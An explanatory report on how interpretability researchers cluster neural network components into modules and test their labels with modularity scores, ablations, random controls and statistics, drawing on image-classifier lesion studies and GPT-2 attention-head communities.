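# How researchers label and validate modules found in neural network component graphs

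## What a module in a component graph is, and what a label claims about it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output. In one approach, which borrows from network science, researchers build a component graph. They draw the parts of the neural network as nodes and join two nodes when the parts connect strongly or act together. They then run a clustering algorithm that divides the graph into groups called modules. A person or a language model looks at what each module responds to and gives it a name, called a label, such as "Texas" or "an before a vowel".

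A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many to study one at a time, but a few thousand labelled modules would make a readable list of parts. However, clustering algorithms return groups for almost any graph, and people can find a name for almost any group. A label such as "plural nouns" seems to describe the job a module does, but often the evidence supports only the weaker claim that its members are active on the same texts.

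### Nodes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a part in layer 2 can affect a part in layer 20 directly. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on one token at a time and consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back to the stream.

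A node can be an attention head, a whole MLP block or a single neuron, and this choice greatly affects how many nodes the graph has. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models. Their graphs have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes are neurons.

Another drawback of neurons is that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, smaller network to rewrite a model's activations in terms of features. Only a few features are active at once, and they match a single recognisable pattern more often than neurons do. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model, while a transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input. The rewriting is inexact. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) substituted transcoder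 features for the MLPs of an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases. Features may also be less necessary than they once seemed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

### Edges

An edge can be computed from the trained weights alone, without running any text through the model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computes C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where W is the matrix through which an earlier part writes to the stream and R is the matrix through which a later part reads from it. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute cosine of the angle between what one adds and what the other detects. Under random orientation C² averages 1/d, where d is the width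 of the stream, so its chance level in GPT-2 small (d = 768) is about 0.0013. A high C means that the weights permit a connection, whether or not the model ever uses it.

Researchers can build a component graph from correlated activations by running the network on many text or image inputs and joining parts whose activations rise and fall together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, marks each attention head as above or below its own median on each of 2,000 inputs, then estimates how well one head's mark predicts another's, given the marks of all the other heads. Correlation is easy to measure, but researchers can easily read too much into it, because two unconnected parts will correlate if the same input drives both.

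Attribution estimates how much a part contributed to one particular output, usually as activation times gradient. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) score a neuron by |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely token. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which is how much log p would change if h were set to zero and the effect were linear. The effect is rarely exactly linear. Ameisen and colleagues use the same idea to compute an edge between two features, multiplying the source's activation by the weight that links it to the target. These edges make up an attribution graph, whose nodes people group into named supernodes.

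Sign conventions affect how many components a prediction appears to rest on. Some components push towards the predicted token and others push away from it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the opposing total is a median of seven times the net across eighteen models. One prediction rests on thousands of components when they are counted by absolute value, but only dozens when measured against the net.

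Co-occurrence edges are calculated from attribution scores. For each of ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues list the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then count how many prompts list both neurons in a pair. Neurons that are listed often tend to have higher raw counts, so the edge weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the count and what would be expected by chance given how often each neuron is listed. If two neurons are each listed on 1 percent of prompts, they would share about 1,000 prompts by chance. Under a simple binomial model, they would need to share roughly 1,250 to reach the study's minimum z-score of 8.

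These choices affect which units are grouped together. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clustered the same hidden units in several ways. Measures based on how inputs drive the units gave fairly similar clusters, as did measures based on how the units affect the output, but there was little agreement between the two kinds of measure. So a module found from correlated activations is initially evidence for a label about inputs, and a label about outputs needs separate support.

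### Modularity

Given a graph, what makes one division into groups better than another? The usual answer is modularity, written Q. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why counting the edges inside groups is not enough: putting every node into one big group would win. Modularity therefore subtracts the number of inside edges one would expect if the edges fell at random while each node kept its degree, the number of edges attached to it. In the form that *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) gives,

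Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over modules, m is the number of edges in the graph, l the number inside the module, and d the sum of its nodes' degrees.

A graph of two triangles joined by a single edge has six nodes and seven edges. The visually obvious division, with each triangle as a module, has the highest Q. Each triangle has three inside edges, and its degrees are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179. Q for the two triangles together is about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one module gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0, and moving one of the two bridging nodes into the other triangle's module gives about 0.12.

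Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) point out in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* that modularity tends to find communities even in random graphs. A positive Q by itself therefore proves little. *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) warns that comparing the partition an algorithm has found with a random partition of the same graph is likely to give a false positive. This is because only the algorithm's partition was chosen for its high score. A fairer comparison is to rewire the graph at random while keeping each node's degree, then run the same search on the rewired graph.

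Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised Q sharply, apparently by making units within a cluster near-copies of one another. A high Q may therefore reflect redundancy rather than the division of labour that the word "module" suggests.

### How the algorithms find groups

Spectral clustering puts the edge weights in a square table with one row and one column per node, then computes the leading eigenvectors of that table or of one derived from it. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each node, and strongly linked nodes tend to receive similar numbers. In the version that Lange and colleagues start from, the table holds actual minus expected edge weight, and the method splits the nodes by the sign of their numbers. For the two triangles, the leading eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, with values closer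 to zero at the two bridging nodes. Other versions use several eigenvectors as coordinates and then apply k-means, which assigns each node to the nearest of k centres. The researcher has to choose k; Xu tried five values from 4 to 12.

*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node as its own module. It visits the nodes in turn and moves each to whichever neighbouring module raises Q most, if any does. In the two triangles, joining the two outer nodes of one triangle raises Q by 0.10, while joining the two bridging nodes raises it by only 0.05. When no move helps, each module becomes a single node of a smaller graph and the process starts again. Louvain can move a node that held a module together into another module, leaving the remaining nodes grouped even though their parts are no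 longer connected. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 25 percent of Louvain's modules were badly connected and up to 16 percent were disconnected. The paper's Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step that can split a module before the graph shrinks, and the paper proves that every module Leiden returns is connected. Neither algorithm guarantees the best possible partition, and a graph can have many partitions that are nearly as good.

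Both algorithms take a resolution setting, γ, which controls the size of the groups. It is easiest to understand in the Constant Potts Model, an alternative to modularity that scores a module as its internal edges minus γ times the number of pairs of nodes in it. Here γ acts as a threshold on density. For the two triangles, any γ between 1/9 and 1 gives the two-triangle division the highest score. Below 1/9, the triangles merge, because one of the nine possible edges between them exists. Above 1, every node becomes its own module. On larger graphs, no single value is obviously right. Shilov and colleagues run Leiden at six settings from 32 to 1,024 and pool the results (the values are large because the edge weights are z-scores). A module called "plural nouns" at one setting may be half of a "nouns" module at another, and the algorithm doesn't determine which to use.

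### Taking a module out

Clustering describes a graph but doesn't show whether a module matters to the network. To test that, researchers intervene, most often by ablation: they remove the module's contribution by replacing its activation, then see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) sets out the case against zero ablation, which is that zero is an arbitrary value for many parts and can push the model into states it never normally enters. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to normal operation, but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input contains a plural noun, for example, mean ablation may leave the information that the noun is plural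 in place.

Replacing an activation with its average can also fail. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a case where the average is taken separately at each position in the text. At a position that only the longest prompt reaches, the average is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation removes nothing.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports results from both on the same units. For Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are near zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. For GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

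The same experiment shows why an ablation needs a control. Mean ablation of the units chosen for grammatical agreement lowered performance by 7.88 percent on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82 percent. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on which units were ablated, and only the remainder is evidence that the chosen units handle agreement.

A matched random control is a random group of components that receives the same treatment as the module and resembles it in the respects that affect damage. Li and Subramani match the number of components and their type, since removing a whole MLP block removes much more than removing a head. Wang also matches the number of heads in each layer. Even a matched control can be too weak a test. On any one prompt most neurons contribute almost nothing, so removing a random handful will usually be harmless, and removing a module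 of highly active neurons will do more damage whatever its label. A stricter control uses other modules that are just as active.

### Four questions about "plural nouns"

Suppose a module consists of twelve neurons spread over a few layers of a language model. Someone looks at the texts on which these neurons are most active, sees "dogs", "chairs" and "many cities", and labels the module "plural nouns". This example is invented, but Shilov and colleagues list a real community of nine neurons that detects the plural ending *-s*.

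One could check on fresh texts whether the twelve neurons act together more often than twelve random neurons from the same layers. They should, because the algorithm chose them for their strong edges. This result would show that the twelve tend to act together, but not why. Xu distinguishes three possible explanations for a cluster of co-active heads, which apply equally well to neurons. The members may jointly perform a function. They may share an upstream driver while adding little to the output. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network compensates for, in which case removing them might help.

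Researchers next test whether intervening on the module changes the model's behaviour. Suppose that after "The dogs in the yard" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and that ablating the module changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. Researchers usually measure such a shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the original probability and q the new one. Here, with natural logarithms, it is about 0.53; identical distributions give zero. If ablating matched random groups gives 0.01, the module is necessary for this prediction. To test sufficiency, researchers keep the module, remove the other components in some stated set (such as all the other neurons in the same layers), and check whether the prediction survives. They can also steer the model by scaling up the module's twelve activations to see whether "are" becomes more likely.

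KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions change, but not which words gain or lose probability. If 41 percent of the probability had moved to unrelated words, with "are" still four times as likely as "is", the figure would again be about 0.53. The most relevant test of the label is therefore whether ablation causes the change the label predicts, and no change where it predicts none. If "plural nouns" is right, ablation should shift the model from "are" to "is" after plural subjects and have no effect after singular ones. It should affect "mice" and "children", even though they lack an *-s*, but not "bus" or "glass". If it affects "bus" but not "mice", the module detects final *s*, which the texts the labeller saw might never have revealed.

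Studies can most easily skip testing the absence half of a label's claim, which is that the module doesn't matter for other tasks, and this half can turn out to be false. Li and Subramani used one attribution method to pick out a set of heads and MLP blocks for each of six tasks. Ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for the other five tasks did. Many of these sets had easily passed the comparison with random components. They mattered to the model in general, so labeling any of them with a task name would have been misleading. Sets of individual neurons did much better on this test.

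The remaining question, about mechanism, is whether the members carry out the steps that the label describes. A functional circuit is a set of components whose interactions carry out an identifiable computation. For agreement between noun and verb, one might expect some neurons to detect the plural at "dogs", attention heads to carry that information to the end of "The dogs in the yard", and other neurons there to raise the probability of "are". The attention heads are necessary because neurons work on one token at a time. The invented module contains no attention heads, so at best it holds the first and last steps of the circuit. An experimenter could silence the detecting neurons and check whether the promoting neurons become less active, or supply a plural signal after a singular noun and check whether the model predicts "are".

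The twelve neurons might also all do the same thing without interacting, each making "are" slightly more likely. The module would still differ from a random group, and it would still change behaviour in just the places the label predicts. The label "plural nouns" would still be accurate, since it names a topic and not an operation, but "detects a plural subject and passes its number to the verb" would be wrong.

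## Neuron clusters in image classifiers, tested by lesions

Much of the statistical testing in this field goes back to work on image classifiers. In 2020 and 2021, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, clustered the neurons of these networks, removed the clusters one piece at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. They called each removal a lesion, a term from neuroscience, where researchers learn about a brain region by studying what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. In this report's terms, a lesion is a zero ablation.

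### Clusterability

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether a trained network, judged by its weights alone, divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Each node in their graph is a neuron, and each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, weighted by the absolute value of the trained weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that links two channels. Neurons in the same layer never share an edge, but they can end up in the same cluster because they connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after.

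The study scores a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of by modularity:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X),

where the sum runs over clusters, W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster X, and vol(X) is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Lower is better. In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has one edge leaving it and degrees that add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of edge weight that crosses a boundary, here one seventh.

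Almost any uneven set of weights can be divided in a way that looks good, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the same clustering algorithm on the shuffled network. They repeated this 50 times (100 times for the largest networks). They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. For the 16-layer classifier VGG-16, the n-cut was 7.800, while the shuffled networks averaged 8.213 with a standard deviation of 0.019.

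That gap is more than twenty standard deviations, but it is small in practical terms. With twelve clusters, an n-cut of 7.8 means that about 65 percent of the edge weight crosses a cluster boundary, compared with 68 percent in the shuffled networks. VGG-16's clusters are slightly more separate than expected by chance, but they are still heavily connected to each other.

The result also depended on training. Small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits beat all 50 shuffles in every run with dropout or no regularisation, but in no run with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, beat its shuffles in only one of 25 runs before pruning. After pruning, which deletes up to 90 percent of the weights, it beat them in nine of ten runs with dropout (with or without an L2 penalty) and in none of the others.

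Two of the experiments count against the idea that clusterability comes from the network dividing a problem into meaningful parts. In one, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, they could memorise the labels, and all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles. Learning therefore matters, but it can consist of memorising noise. The other experiment mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate kinds of image, the mixture should have produced cleaner clusters, and so a lower n-cut, than either dataset alone. Its n-cut was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

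Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modular structure guarantees that modules specialise in different functions. They found that it generally did not, except at extreme levels of structural modularity. Researchers who find a cluster in the weights have reason to look for a function, but they need a different kind of experiment to find one.

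### The first lesions

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, included a lesion experiment. It split each cluster by layer because removing a whole cluster would damage any network, given the clusters' size, and because early layers represent different things from late ones. To count as important, a piece had to contain at least 5 percent of its layer's neurons, and removing it had to lower accuracy by more than one percentage point. The drop also had to be larger than the drop from removing any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. In a network trained on small pictures of clothing, many pieces did significantly more damage when removed than random sets did, but still lowered accuracy by less than one point.

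The same paper removed important clusters two at a time to test how they depend on each other. Suppose that removing an early cluster X lowers performance by 10 points, removing a later cluster Y lowers it by 4, and removing both still lowers it by 10. Removing Y does no further damage once X is gone, and the paper conjectures that all the useful information reaching Y comes from X. This is an early attempt to turn a list of clusters into something like a circuit diagram, but the paper warns that it offers "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

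In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues developed these lesion tests into a general procedure. They ran it on small digit classifiers, a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, and three ImageNet networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18).

They built each graph in two ways, one using absolute weights, as before, and the other using the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activations over a validation set. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it detects any relationship in which one quantity consistently rises with the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. They took the activations before the network sets negative values to zero, because how far a neuron falls below zero may carry information. Both graphs discard signs, so two neurons that always oppose each other are linked as strongly as two that always agree.

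Spectral clustering then divided the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. The researchers clustered the whole network at once and, separately, each layer together with its neighbours. They did both with two kinds of edge, which gave four partitions per network. They split the whole-network clusters by layer and called the pieces subclusters. They then compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

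### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues measure two properties of a group of neurons, neither of which requires knowing the group's function. They reason from an idealised modular network. If the overall task needs every sub-task, and only one group performs each sub-task, then removing a group should hurt performance, which they call importance. If each group performs only one sub-task, its neurons should respond to related features of the input, which they call coherence.

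Importance is the drop in the network's test accuracy after the lesion. The study tests necessity, with a matched random control, but does not test sufficiency. Researchers later ran both kinds of test on groups of neurons in language models.

Coherence has three measures:

- **Class range.** This is the largest accuracy drop on any class minus the smallest. If a lesion costs 30 points on dogs and nothing on trucks, and every other class falls in between, the range is 30. If it costs six points on every class, the range is zero.
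- **Visualisation score.** An optimiser adjusts an image, step by step, to make the summed absolute activation of the group as large as possible. The score is the total it reaches. A high score means that a single image can drive the whole group, although some of the neurons may be driven strongly down instead of up.
- **Output entropy.** The researchers feed that optimised image to the network and measure how widely the predicted probabilities spread over the classes. Low entropy means that the network assigns the image mostly to one class.

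Class range and output entropy concern classes, so they are relevant to labels such as "dog neurons". The visualisation score could be high for a group that responds to diagonal stripes and is unrelated to any particular class.

### The Fisher statistic

Each subcluster gets a percentile for its rank among its 19 random counterparts. Centring the twenty possible ranks gives values of 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. Low values are the interesting ones, because a subcluster at 0.025 on importance did more damage when lesioned than any of the 19 random groups.

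To combine the n percentiles from one network, the researchers compute the Fisher statistic,

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p,

where p is a subcluster's percentile. If the clusters were no different from random groups, all twenty values would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. (It would be exactly 1 if the percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1.) The highest possible value is 3.69, when every subcluster beats all its random counterparts.

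If a network's three subclusters score 0.025, 0.025 and 0.925, their negative logarithms are 3.69, 3.69 and 0.08, which average to an F of about 2.49. That is far above 0.98, even though the third subcluster did less damage than 18 of its 19 random counterparts. Three subclusters that all score 0.225, each more damaging than 15 of its 19 counterparts, are more consistent but give an F of only 1.49. The negative logarithm rises steeply near zero, so a few very damaging subclusters can raise F much more than weak ones lower it.

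Under the null hypothesis, 2nF approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so F can be converted into a p-value. The first example has a p-value of 0.02 and the second 0.18. For the smaller networks, Hod and colleagues trained five copies, averaged the five p-values, and corrected the average using the distribution of the mean of five uniform random numbers. They chose this method because a single very low p-value affects it less. Each ImageNet result comes from one network.

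With five networks for each measure, four partitions and four measures, the study has 80 p-values. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about four of them would pass by chance even if there were no real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / 80, and counts every p-value up to that one as significant. Here the cut-off fell at 0.025, the value for rank 40, so half of the tests passed. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false positives among them to 5 percent, or about two of the 40. It assumes independent tests, but these 80 reuse the same networks and partitions, so the 5 percent limit is not strictly guaranteed.

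### The effect measure

A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is, so the researchers also report an effect measure, the average over subclusters of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the subcluster's own result and μ is the mean result of its random counterparts. The measure runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference. A subcluster scores 1.33 if lesioning it does twice as much damage as lesioning its random counterparts does on average.

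The table gives the accuracy drop and class range for clusters made from weights across the whole network. Higher values of either mean that the subclusters look more specialised than random groups.

| Network and training images | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
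| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 0.407 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |

The evidence that subclusters are important is clearest in VGG-16. Its Fisher statistic is 2.54 (p = 3 × 10⁻²³), and its effect measure of 1.205 corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of a random group. The same subclusters score 0.49 on class range, well below the null value, which means that these lesions spread their damage over the classes more evenly than random lesions did, even though they did more damage. These groups seem to contribute something that most classes need.

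Across all four partitions, 19 of the 20 accuracy-drop tests remained significant after the correction, but only two of the 20 class-range tests and four of the 20 entropy tests did. The visualisation score was significant in 15 of 20 tests, including all eight on ImageNet networks. So the clusters often contained neurons that one image could excite together, but rarely neurons that specialised in one class.

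Some of the success on visualisation scores follows from how the researchers formed the groups. The highest Fisher statistic in the study's main results, 2.67, is for the CIFAR-10 network with each layer clustered by correlated activations. If neurons tend to be active on the same images, an optimiser can be expected to find an image that excites them all. Clusters made from weights don't have this advantage, so their scores of 1.72 to 2.23 on VGG-16 and VGG-19 are better evidence. Overall, Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of graph, although they had expected the weight graphs to do worse because computing them involves no data.

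### Why the two numbers disagree

In the CIFAR-10 row of the table, class range has a Fisher statistic of 2.12 (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). The effect measure is 0.407, which corresponds to a range about a quarter as wide as a random group's. A reader who saw only the Fisher statistic and p-value would wrongly conclude that this network is full of class-specific modules.

Both numbers can be right. For example, a network might have two subclusters, where lesioning one does ten times as much damage as lesioning an average random group and lesioning the other does none. Their percentiles are 0.025 and 0.975, so F is 1.86, nearly twice its null value. Their effect scores are 1.82 and 0, which average 0.91. The Fisher statistic is high because of the first subcluster's low percentile. The effect measure is below 1 because no subcluster can score more than 2, however much damage lesioning it does, and the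 harmless subcluster scores 0. The plain average damage, which neither number measures, is five times that of random groups.

Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure as a positive result, because it means the method has found some specialised groups. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a few groups worth studying, but it is weak support for general claims about a network's modules. Of the 20 accuracy-drop tests, only five had an effect measure more than two standard errors above 1, and four of those were for VGG-16. In most of the other partitions, the typical subcluster mattered less than a random group of neurons.

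Redundancy could also explain the high scores. If the algorithm groups four neurons that are near-copies of each other, removing the group deletes every copy of their signal, while removing four random neurons from the layer usually leaves a copy behind. The group would look important and coherent even if it performed no interesting sub-task.

The researchers give two arguments that redundancy does not fully explain the results. First, clustering by correlated activations should catch copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably give more important or coherent groups. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies. The Fisher statistics for accuracy drop rose slightly for the two correlation-based partitions (from 1.40 to 1.48 and from 1.56 to 1.76) and fell for the two weight-based ones (from 1.50 to 1.27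 and from 1.15 to 0.94). These mixed results make the second argument weaker than the first. The paper's appendix also lists identical lesion and visualisation figures for these networks, presumably because of a copying error, so the visualisation scores are best not compared.

The number of clusters, k, seems to have mattered less. When the researchers clustered neurons by weights across the whole of each regularised CIFAR-10 network, the statistic for accuracy drop was 1.85 with 8 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16.

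### A screen for groups worth studying

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve a closer look. They did not design it to identify a group's sub-task or how groups relate to each other, and they caution that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of anything a person could understand. The method produces no labels because each subcluster's result is only a few numbers, such as a six-point drop in accuracy and a percentile of 0.025, and a group that detects fur could have the same numbers as a group that detects wheels.

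The researchers came close to labeling clusters in one example, where they trained fully connected networks to add two handwritten digits, shown side by side, modulo 10. They then drew a picture of each first-layer cluster from the correlations between its neurons and the pixels. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of neurons. "Left digit" would be a fair first guess at a label for some of them. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had designed the task to have two parts, and nobody has a list of the parts into which VGG-16 divides the recognition of a thousand kinds of object.

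In the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which revisits both 2021 papers, Filan (2024) concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups of neurons, "although not all groups of neurons found are so". A significant statistic for the whole network gives little evidence about any one group, so anyone who wants to label a group has to look at the results for that group.

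### Clusters by input and clusters by output

The Berkeley group found that weights and correlations gave clusters of similar quality. Whether two methods put the same neurons together is a separate question, and Lange and colleagues examined it in their small digit classifiers. They defined four ways in which two hidden units can be similar. Two are upstream measures, which concern how inputs drive the units:

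- **Covariance:** how strongly the two activations vary together across images.
- **Input sensitivity:** whether changes to the same pixels move both units.

The other two are downstream measures, which concern what the units do to the output:

- **Output sensitivity:** whether changing either unit moves the network's final layer in the same direction, or in exactly the opposite one.
- **Loss Hessian:** the second derivative of the network's error with respect to both units, which is large when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

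Each measure also has a normalised version, which keeps a few highly variable units from dominating, so there are eight measures in total. The researchers compared clusters only within the same layer of the same network, so any disagreement had to come from the choice of measure. They had predicted that all eight would broadly agree, and were surprised by the split between upstream and downstream clusters described earlier.

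They also repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks with random weights. The upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present before it. Two downstream methods can therefore return similar clusters in a network that has learned nothing, so their agreement is poor evidence that a cluster reflects a learned function. Training brought the upstream and downstream clusters slightly closer together, but they remained far apart.

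The distinction between upstream and downstream groupings helps interpret the lesion results. Correlated activation and the visualisation score are both upstream measures, while class range is measured at the output. On the CIFAR-10 network, clustering each layer by correlations gave 2.67 on the visualisation score and 1.03 on class range, roughly as expected if the two kinds of grouping differ. This difference can't be the full explanation, because the weight-based clusters in VGG-16 show a similar contrast (1.72 and 0.49), and Lange and colleagues studied only small networks trained on digits.

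A class-by-class lesion test is a suitable check on a label that is meant to identify which classes a correlation-based cluster helps the network to recognise. Hod and colleagues ran this test on ten correlation-based partitions, and none had a significant result.

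## Communities of attention heads named after heads already understood

The clusters in image classifiers had no ready-made names, because nobody knew in advance what any of the neurons did. But researchers have worked out what a few dozen attention heads in GPT-2 small do, so they can cluster the heads and name a community after the understood heads in it. Wang does this with a graph built from weights. The drawback is that the other heads in the community get the same label without anyone having examined them.

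### Induction heads and name movers

Induction heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, completing sequences of the form A B … A with B (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position where "Mrs" was recorded as the previous token and copies the token there, "Okafor".

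Induction heads work on any tokens, so researchers can find them with random text. Wang gives the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Each head's score is how much it attends from a token in the copy to the token that followed the same token in the first block. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5, 6 and 7.

Name-mover heads belong to another known circuit. After "Anna and Tom sat down. Tom passed the salt to", the sensible next word is "Anna". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) explain in *Talking Heads* that inhibition heads reduce a name-mover head's attention to the repeated name, so the name-mover head copies the other name.

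### The coupling coefficient

Wang scores each pair of heads with the coupling coefficient introduced earlier, C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where the earlier head writes through W, the later head reads through R, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each pair has three coefficients because a head reads the stream through a different R for its queries, keys and values. The head compares its query at the current position with the key at every position it could attend to, attends most where the two match, and brings back values from there. A previous-token head, for instance, affects an induction head through the induction head's keys.

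The square of C is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ.

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two. If a reader has 90 percent of its squared weight on one direction and 10 percent on a perpendicular one, C² is 0.9 for a writer that uses only the first direction and 0.1 for a writer that uses only the second.

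The chance level also follows from this form. In a stream of width d, the squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly rotated direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/d with each axis. A weighted average of these terms has the same expected value whatever the weights, so E[C²] = 1/d.

The z-score is (C² − 1/d) divided by the standard deviation that random rotations would produce. Wang derives that spread exactly, and in the notation above it comes to

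Var(C²) = 2 (Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

When heads spread their weight over many directions, the two sums are small and C² varies little by chance, so even a modest coupling can have a large z. In Wang's example, one pair has a z of 15.7, while perpendicular heads would score −36. Since z is linear in C² and zero at the chance level, this pair's C² is only about 44 percent above chance.

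In randomly initialised models, 2 to 3 percent of head pairs have a z-score above 2, and about as many have one below −2. In trained GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs are above 2 for keys and 34 percent are below −2. Training evidently makes some pairs of heads share directions more than chance would predict, and others less.

### Five communities in GPT-2 small

Averaged over the three channels, 47 percent of pairs have a z above 2, so this test can't pick out unusual pairs. Wang instead compares each coefficient with those of other pairs that use the same channel and are the same number of layers apart, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5 percent. This keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges. Two heads are linked if at least one of their three channels survives, and the link's weight is the number of surviving channels. Of the 144 heads, 133 form one connected part with 717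 links.

The Louvain algorithm divides this part into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of Q = 0.283. Wang doesn't report Q for rewired graphs, so this value alone doesn't show that the division is better than chance. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the division doesn't simply separate the heads by layer.

The known heads are more informative. All five induction heads fall in the community of 30, as does the previous-token head that couples most strongly to their keys. Random groups of the same sizes would put all five in one community about once in 440 times. The true chance is higher, because heads in neighbouring layers that share a strong writer are likely to end up together anyway.

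Two of the three name-mover heads are in the same community of 30 heads, so a researcher who had started from name movers could have given the community a different name. Individual heads can also have more than one role. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) notes that a head known for suppressing names also has a high induction score.

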